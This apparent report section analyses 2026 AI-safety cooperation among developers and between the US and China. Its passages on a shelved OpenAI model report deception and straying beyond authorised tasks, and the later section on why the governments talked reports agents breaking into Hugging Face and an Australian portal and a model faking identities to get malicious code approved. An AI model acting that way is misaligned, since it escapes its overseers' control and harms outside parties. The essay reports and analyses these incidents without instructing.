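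In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (ways to get round a model's safeguards); threats of theft or tampering; and dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. Members may use this information only for safety and security.

Companies can tell each other about jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, without giving up much, because a list of jailbreaks doesn't reveal how to build a better model. Each company also gains from an early warning, since a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on another's. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that members would soon hold back information if sharing it helped their competitors or exposed them to penalties or lawsuits.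 It therefore recommends keeping voluntary sharing separate from compulsory incident reports.

By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols and used them to write guidance on cyber and biological risks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum says these exchanges led to concrete improvements but describes the improvements only in general terms. A member could read the others' warnings and contribute few of its own, though it would risk losing their goodwill. The members' agreement does not oblige them to delay or abandon a model.

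All six of the Forum's members are American companies. The Forum plans to share information with other frontier developers, but Chinese ones would be awkward partners because OpenAI has accused China's DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Companies in the two countries may still want to exchange warnings about terrorists or criminals, but they would have to trust each other not to use the exchange to learn about one another's models.

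### Anthropic's promises

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development on its own. In June, Quartz quoted the company's warning that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". Anthropic said any credible slowdown would need several leading developers in several countries to stop on the same conditions and check on one another. In November, critics cited the February decision in a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

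If Anthropic had paused under its original commitments, rivals would have gained a slightly safer world and some of its customers without pausing themselves. By dropping the commitments, Anthropic protected its own position, but the public lost a safeguard and other developers lost an example they might have followed. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* recounts that Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, told Axios the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. A law would have bound rivals too, removing Anthropic's main reason for dropping its commitments.

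In September, Anthropic unilaterally promised to give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access an employee has, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic bears the cost and the risk of leaks, while rivals can read the published findings for free. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them.

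Access to Anthropic's internal data allowed METR to estimate, in its assessment of 5 November, that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. This criticism is reassuring, because an evaluator that depends on a company for access might be tempted to judge it leniently.

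However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That is a good reason on safety grounds, but a company that wanted only to protect its trade secrets would have redacted the same evidence. The redactions stopped rivals from free-riding on Anthropic's methods, and they meant the public had to rely on METR's judgement.

Five days later, in an amended filing for its share listing, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. Admitting this early was more cautious than waiting for proof. But Anthropic may have sacrificed little by doing so, because investors can read the statement as either a warning about risk or a promise of rapid growth.

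### A delayed model and a filtered one

Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

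OpenAI lost sales and whatever it had spent on the model. Its users avoided a less reliable product, and its rivals faced less competition for a few weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Astra second to Fable, while the research organisation Epoch AI found the two roughly equal. OpenAI therefore seems to have stayed near the front despite the delay.

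OpenAI also had selfish reasons to wait. After the attack on Hugging Face, another incident could have driven away customers, led regulators to intervene and disrupted its plans to sell shares. The case shows that a developer will accept a short delay when a model fails its tests and a better one is nearly ready, but not that it would hold back for a year while its rivals pulled ahead.

The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot, a Chinese open-weight developer, had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had on this test.

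Moonshot's filter benefited potential victims of cyberattacks everywhere, but left Moonshot with a weaker model. Security companies that use AI to find flaws in their own systems may have preferred the unfiltered version. A rival could free-ride by keeping the material that Moonshot removed and advertising a higher score. Even so, Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an Artificial Analysis index in early December. The filter evidently didn't weaken the model enough for Moonshot to fall behind its closest competitors.

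The benefit was also limited. The model still passed 81 per cent of the test, and because Moonshot published the weights in November, anyone with enough skill and computing power can try to train the missing knowledge back in. Even so, the case shows that at least one Chinese developer was willing to give something up for safety without a treaty or an agreement with its American rivals.

### The joint statement on cryptography

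On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first and were withholding their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies will move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned.

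In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published two cryptographic attacks in detail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that one significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. The companies gave up the scientific credit for publishing once the weaknesses concerned cryptography that people rely on.

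Anthropic and OpenAI also have to pay for a faster migration and for stronger safeguards on their models. Everyone who uses the internet gains from the warning, including rival developers who contributed nothing. This free-riding does little harm, because the two companies needed to protect their own systems anyway. They couldn't legally have made much money from the weaknesses, and a criminal attack would have hurt them along with everyone else.

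The most serious drawback is that other developers learn from the announcement what their own models might be able to find. The companies acknowledge that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing this research. They are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't check their claim to have reported them promptly.

In this case, two direct competitors cooperated over a dangerous capability, which involved secrecy and expense. But neither agreed to stop training stronger models. The American government also helped them decide what to disclose and when, so the case is weak evidence about whether they could have coordinated as well on their own, or with a developer in China.

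### When a government rejects a company's terms

Governments can also make restraint more expensive. In July 2025, Anthropic won a contract with the US Defense Department, and Claude became the first frontier model authorised for its classified networks, according to Fudan University. Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear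 the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

Anthropic lost government business because of its limits, and a less demanding rival could take that business over. It gained some public goodwill, and Atlas Daily reports that its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after it refused the Pentagon's demands. But the app is free to download, so this is weaker evidence of customer loyalty than a large contract would be.

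The Pentagon increased what Askell and colleagues call Anthropic's "exposure". Other developers now know that they may lose more than a single contract if they insist on conditions their government dislikes. The Pentagon would have found it much harder to replace Anthropic if all the leading developers had insisted on the same two limits, but a joint refusal to supply a customer could break competition law.

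Supporters of the government can reasonably object that an elected administration, rather than a private company, should decide how the armed forces use their tools. The same argument would apply if a company wanted to share safety research with a Chinese developer or promise a foreign customer that it would never cut off a model. A foreign partner that wants a lasting promise therefore needs the consent of both the company and its home government.

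## What governments have done as models grew stronger

Governments have talked more with each other about AI as models have become more capable, but neither leading power has accepted a binding international limit. The London think tank Chatham House argued in 2026 that this is unlikely to change without a crisis. It expects lasting rules to appear only when "the political costs of inaction clearly exceed the costs of coordination".

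The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and could regulate them at home, so Chatham House thinks the country has no incentive to bind them through a treaty. China can't accept inspections that would expose confidential model weights and training methods to outsiders. Both countries hope AGI will give them an advantage no rival could match.

The argument about China is more convincing than the one about the United States. An American law can restrain OpenAI but not DeepSeek, and the main point of a treaty is to restrain the other side's companies. If American leaders feared Chinese models enough, they would want a treaty even if they could regulate their own industry well. China's objection is harder to answer, though better verification tools might reveal fewer secrets.

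Chatham House also argues that governments lack the means to enforce an agreement. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement its AI Act, while the largest cloud companies may invest $527 billion in 2026, or more than €1 billion a day. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because a regulator doesn't need as much money as the companies it oversees. The shortage of technical staff is more serious, since a regulator that can't test a model has to trust the company that built it.

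A theory that expects cooperation only after a crisis is hard to test, because if a bad accident doesn't lead to a treaty, the theory's defenders can say the accident wasn't bad enough. Cooperation has followed a crisis before. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, but both governments had survived that crisis and could still negotiate. A disaster caused by a superintelligence might leave nobody to negotiate, and a smaller disaster might just lead each side to blame the other.

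### From Beijing to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

AI came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model had recently exposed serious flaws in software, and banks were hurrying to repair their systems. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep criminals, terrorists and other "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). He added that he didn't think the talks would be happening if China were ahead in AI.

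By September, each government suspected that calls to slow AI were a trick to help the other. Trump called fears about human extinction a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit China, while Chinese leaders thought American "fearmongering" was meant to help the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). China had reason to be suspicious, because an equal slowdown would tend to keep the United States ahead.

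On 20 September, four days before Trump was to receive Xi at the White House, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment, the issue Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei had also reported that the US would ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

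The leaders finished their meetings without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). The two governments then published statements announcing a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The AI measures did not include threat-sharing between laboratories or chip controls.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other of serious incidents. But he made no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), and he warned that "our interests will not always coincide". Trump had recently told CBS that he didn't mind "guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China.

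Trump and Xi discussed AI again when they met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither his account nor China's mentions a separate session of the new dialogue, which both governments had promised for November, so the two sides may have discussed AI only as part of the leaders' conversation.

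### What the two governments say they agreed

The American and Chinese accounts of these meetings don't always match.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Practical deals and "strategic stability" | "Strategic stability" as a doctrine for the whole relationship |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", meeting next by November, and a channel for SI incidents | An "AI Dialogue", meeting next in November, and a channel for AI incidents |
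| Shenzhen, November | Humans always involved in military decisions that use AI | More communication about AI's security risks; AI always under human control |

In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu calls the result of the May summit "a mutually useful ambiguity", because both governments claimed stability but meant different things by it. This vagueness helps leaders hold a successful summit, but it would be much less useful in an agreement to limit AI, because each side could later accuse the other of breaking a promise it never thought it had made.

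The September statements match closely, which is good evidence that both governments accepted the dialogue and the channel. They differ mainly over what to call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but the Chinese statement still used "AI".

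The difference in November matters more. Bessent called the pledge on military AI one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. China's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), says only that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". China may have described the same pledge more vaguely, or Bessent may have claimed more than Xi had agreed to.

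Bessent also described the pledge in two ways, both quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions", but later said no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Only the second version would allow drones to choose their own targets after a general launches an attack.

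A promise limits a government only if others can tell when the government has broken it. The incident channel doesn't yet meet this condition, because nobody has said publicly which incidents a government must report. As late as 17 November, public statements didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The military pledge has no published definition of "involved" and no inspections. The two countries have agreed to talk and to build a channel, but not to any limit that either could enforce.

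### When a government would use the channel

Even without a duty to report, a government may have its own reasons to send a warning. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company. If Washington says nothing, there is a 20 per cent chance that Beijing will mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate, at a cost of 100 to the United States. A warning cuts this chance to 5 per cent. It therefore saves the United States an expected

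(0.20 − 0.05) × 100 = 15

Washington should send the warning if the secrets and embarrassment it gives away cost less than 15.

More capable AI makes this decision harder to predict. An attack by a stronger agent could do more damage and provoke worse retaliation, so Washington would have more reason to give a warning. But China would also learn more from the warning about what the best American models can do. If the harm from retaliation and the harm from revealing secrets both doubled, Washington would make the same choice.

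The channel also depends on honesty. A government could attack on purpose and then blame a runaway AI. If Beijing suspected this, the warning might cut the chance of retaliation only to 15 per cent and would then be worth 5 instead of 15. A few false warnings could make the channel useless for real accidents.

Governments have less reason to report an accident that the other side would never notice. If an American developer stopped a model's escape attempt in time, Washington would not need to inform Beijing in order to avoid retaliation, although Chinese researchers could learn a lot from the case. The two governments would probably have to agree to require reports of such near misses, or at least make a habit of exchanging them.

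The channel also leaves out everyone else. A warning to Beijing would not have helped Australia in June, when, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal.

### What each side gave up

Neither government has had to give up much so far. The United States would reveal some information about its companies' failures if it used the channel, but it has kept its chip controls and its freedom to develop AI. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that a new rule tightening those controls took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

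China agreed to talk about AI without getting its main demand on chips. It would have to share information about its own failures, but it has not accepted inspections or limits on its models. Beijing also kept other bargaining tools. By November, shipments of rare earths were still far below their level before the trade war escalated, and China had bought only a fraction of the farm goods other than soybeans that it had promised to buy.

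Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that China had learned not to keep its side of a promise "all at once" and would proceed "step by step". This approach is sensible with a partner that might change its mind, but slow compared with the pace of AI progress.

### Why the two governments talked

**Fear of misuse** was the reason Bessent gave for the May talks. A criminal group with a powerful hacking model could attack banks in New York or Shanghai, so both governments gain from keeping such models away from criminals. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that experts also saw cybersecurity as a promising area for cooperation before the September summit. Xi said during that visit that the two countries should guard together against malicious uses of AI.

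But Washington also sees China as part of the problem. In November, Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. The September statements announced only a general dialogue and a channel, and didn't mention the protocol announced in May. If the shared fear of criminals were the main reason for cooperating, that protocol should have become more detailed over the year.

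**Alarm at escaping AI agents** fits the timing of that channel well. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models soon after. In August the public learned that an Anthropic model had invented identities during a British security test and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code. Bessent proposed incident alerts a few weeks later.

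These accidents may explain why the governments wanted a warning system by September, though not why the talks began in May. They also give Chatham House's theory some support, since several small crises preceded a small step towards cooperation. The evidence is weak, though, because a summit was already due in September and both leaders wanted something to announce.

**Trade bargaining** may have provided that opportunity. Bessent led the AI talks for the United States while negotiating tariffs with the same Chinese officials. At the September summit, the governments extended their trade truce by two months and continued to plan tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An AI hotline is easy to promise and can make a summit look productive when the harder trade talks are going slowly.

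The new American chip rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still called for more coordination on AI safety. That the trade dispute didn't stop the AI talks suggests AI is more than a bargaining chip. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi are expected to discuss an extension in Miami in December. If the truce collapses but the incident channel survives, trade can't have been the channel's main purpose.

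Bessent said the United States could talk because it was **confident of being ahead**. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues makes this plausible, since a leader with a comfortable lead can take more precautions. But in April, according to the Miami Herald, Bessent put the lead at only three to six months. That may be enough time for a government to exchange test methods, but it is too little for a long pause.

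Some Chinese commentators believed the opposite, that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing. Asia Times reports that they pointed to China's new AI partnerships with 28 countries. We can't tell from the talks who is right, because a leading country might propose a hotline whether it felt confident or worried. If the United States lost its lead and kept talking, Bessent's explanation would look wrong.

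A less friendly motive is to **learn about the other side**. Former American officials argued in July that safety talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses, as Chow reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). China can presumably learn about the United States in the same way. Both sides may therefore attend mainly to gather information and share little themselves, so neither would learn much.

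Governments can have all these motives at once. Both sides fear misuse and runaway agents, so both could gain from cooperating, and the regular trade summits make it easy to start talking. But because they are rivals, they avoid agreeing to anything that would affect who wins.

### Five security problems

RAND researchers have identified five national security problems that AGI could create. In 2025, RAND examined how each might lead the United States and China towards conflict, competition or cooperation. The table compares these incentives with what the two governments had done by early December 2026.

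| Problem | Incentives | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| AGI suddenly provides a decisive weapon | Each wants to have it first | No limits |
| AGI shifts economic and military power | One side's relative gain is the other's loss | No limits; tighter American chip controls |
| Non-experts can make weapons of mass destruction | Both could be victims | Talks on misuse and testing |
| AI acts on its own, outside human control | Both could be victims | A promised incident channel |
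| The path to AGI causes instability | Neither wants an accidental war, but each fears falling behind | A planned agreement on military crisis communications; Bessent's account of the military AI pledge |

The two governments have made progress only on problems that threaten both of them, which supports the view that shared danger makes cooperation self-interested. But these problems were also the easiest to discuss, so the record can't show whether the governments cooperated because they were afraid or because they had to give up so little.

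A measure that required sacrifice to reduce a danger both sides fear would be a better test. For example, the United States and China could forbid developers to publish the weights of any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The ban would hurt China more, because its leading developers compete by publishing weights. In September, Bessent said he expected the talks to cover both open and closed models (Curi and Caputo, 2026, in *Scoop*). If China accepted such a ban without getting anything in return, fear would be the likely reason.

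More capable AI makes all five problems worse, so it gives governments more reason to compete as well as to cooperate. This may be why a hotline and tighter chip controls both came in 2026. Cooperation could also fail if one problem made another harder to solve. For example, a government that thought its rival was close to a decisive weapon would be less willing to report its own accidents, because a report might reveal how far behind it was.

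### What countries without a lead want

Other countries could suffer from an AI accident, but they have little say over the systems that might cause one. Chatham House finds that many of them care more about getting access to AI than about regulating it strictly. A government that fears being left without chips or models won't want to offend the countries that supply them.

**Europe** wants protection from dangerous AI systems, but it also wants investment and its own AI companies. Its large market gives it some influence, and its AI Act lets it demand information from American developers. But Chatham House argues that the Brussels effect hasn't yet appeared in AI, because countries that might have copied Europe's rules have turned to lighter ones or to deals with the leading powers. Europe has also shifted its focus from safety towards competitiveness.

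ASML's chip-making machines give Europe a stronger but riskier form of leverage, and Washington would take seriously a threat to withhold them. If Europe carried out the threat, ASML would lose some of its best customers, and the United States could retaliate by withholding parts that ASML needs. Europe would also have to persuade the Dutch government, which controls the exports.

**India** wants compute, investment and a say in the rules. Its very large number of AI users and engineers makes it valuable to American developers that need to grow. India can threaten to make it harder for these companies to operate there, but its own businesses would suffer if they lost access to the best models. Its leverage should grow if Indian firms learn to run good open-weight models themselves, because they could then manage without any single supplier.

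**The Gulf states** want to become a centre of AI infrastructure. They have traded money, energy and political support for American chips. This got them computing power faster than most countries could get it, but they still need American permission to expand. Their investments give them some protection, since an American company that depends on Gulf money will argue against cutting off their chip supply.

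Poorer countries often want affordable models, reliable electricity and protection from AI's harms. Few have enough customers or capital to bargain with, though some have important minerals. Their main strength at the United Nations is their number of votes, which gives them a say in the General Assembly, but the Assembly can't make a frontier developer hand over its models.

The United States has begun to organise some of these countries through Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply chain for chips and AI. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026 and India in February. Chatham House describes the approach as a "coalition of capabilities", in which countries exchange economic benefits without needing to share values. Such a coalition could include countries that would never sign a joint declaration on democracy, but a member that joined for chips could leave if China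 offered better ones.

### Delhi, the United Nations and Shanghai

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the fourth in a series of international meetings and the first in the Global South. The series began in 2023 with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The new name reflects a shift in focus from preventing disasters to spreading AI's benefits.

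The Delhi summit gave India much of the voice it wanted. Dozens of countries endorsed the summit's declaration, including China and the United States, although the United States had refused to sign the declaration of the previous summit in Paris. But the Delhi declaration is voluntary, so the leading powers could sign it while giving up almost nothing. At the same summit, the American delegation rejected global governance of AI.

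The United Nations has created two bodies that give smaller countries a more regular role. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence about AI's risks and benefits, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets governments discuss what to do about them. In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

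The panel might help with the disagreement about facts that worries Chatham House, though it can't limit anyone's AI. In a stag hunt, each side needs to know that the other also believes in the danger. A report by scientists from many countries, including China, would be harder to dismiss as propaganda than a warning from an American company. But the report would still depend on developers for much of its evidence, and an American government that rejects the panel may ignore its findings.

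In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, to help countries coordinate rules and share the technology. A year later, China announced AI partnerships, mainly with countries in the Global South. China gains customers and influence from this approach, and its partners gain an alternative to American suppliers.

Trump again opposed global AI rules at the November summit in Shenzhen, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's position sounds more cooperative, but it also serves China's interests, since China has fewer chips and so more to gain from shared technology. Beijing has also rejected calls to slow its own frontier models.

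Competition between the United States and China can help a poorer country get a better deal. Suppose the United States offers the country models worth 10, on condition that it adopts safety rules that reduce its benefit by 4. The offer is worth 6, so the country should accept if it has no alternative. If China offers slightly weaker models worth 8 with no conditions, the country should choose those. The United States could then make the better offer by dropping the safety rules.

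If both powers insisted on the same rules, the American offer would be worth 6 and the Chinese one 4. The country would accept the American models and follow the rules, but it would be 2 worse off than with China's unconditional offer. Cooperation between the two powers could therefore make AI safer for poorer countries while leaving them with less bargaining power. Poorer countries have good reason to want the two governments to agree on safety, but also to want to take part in the negotiations.
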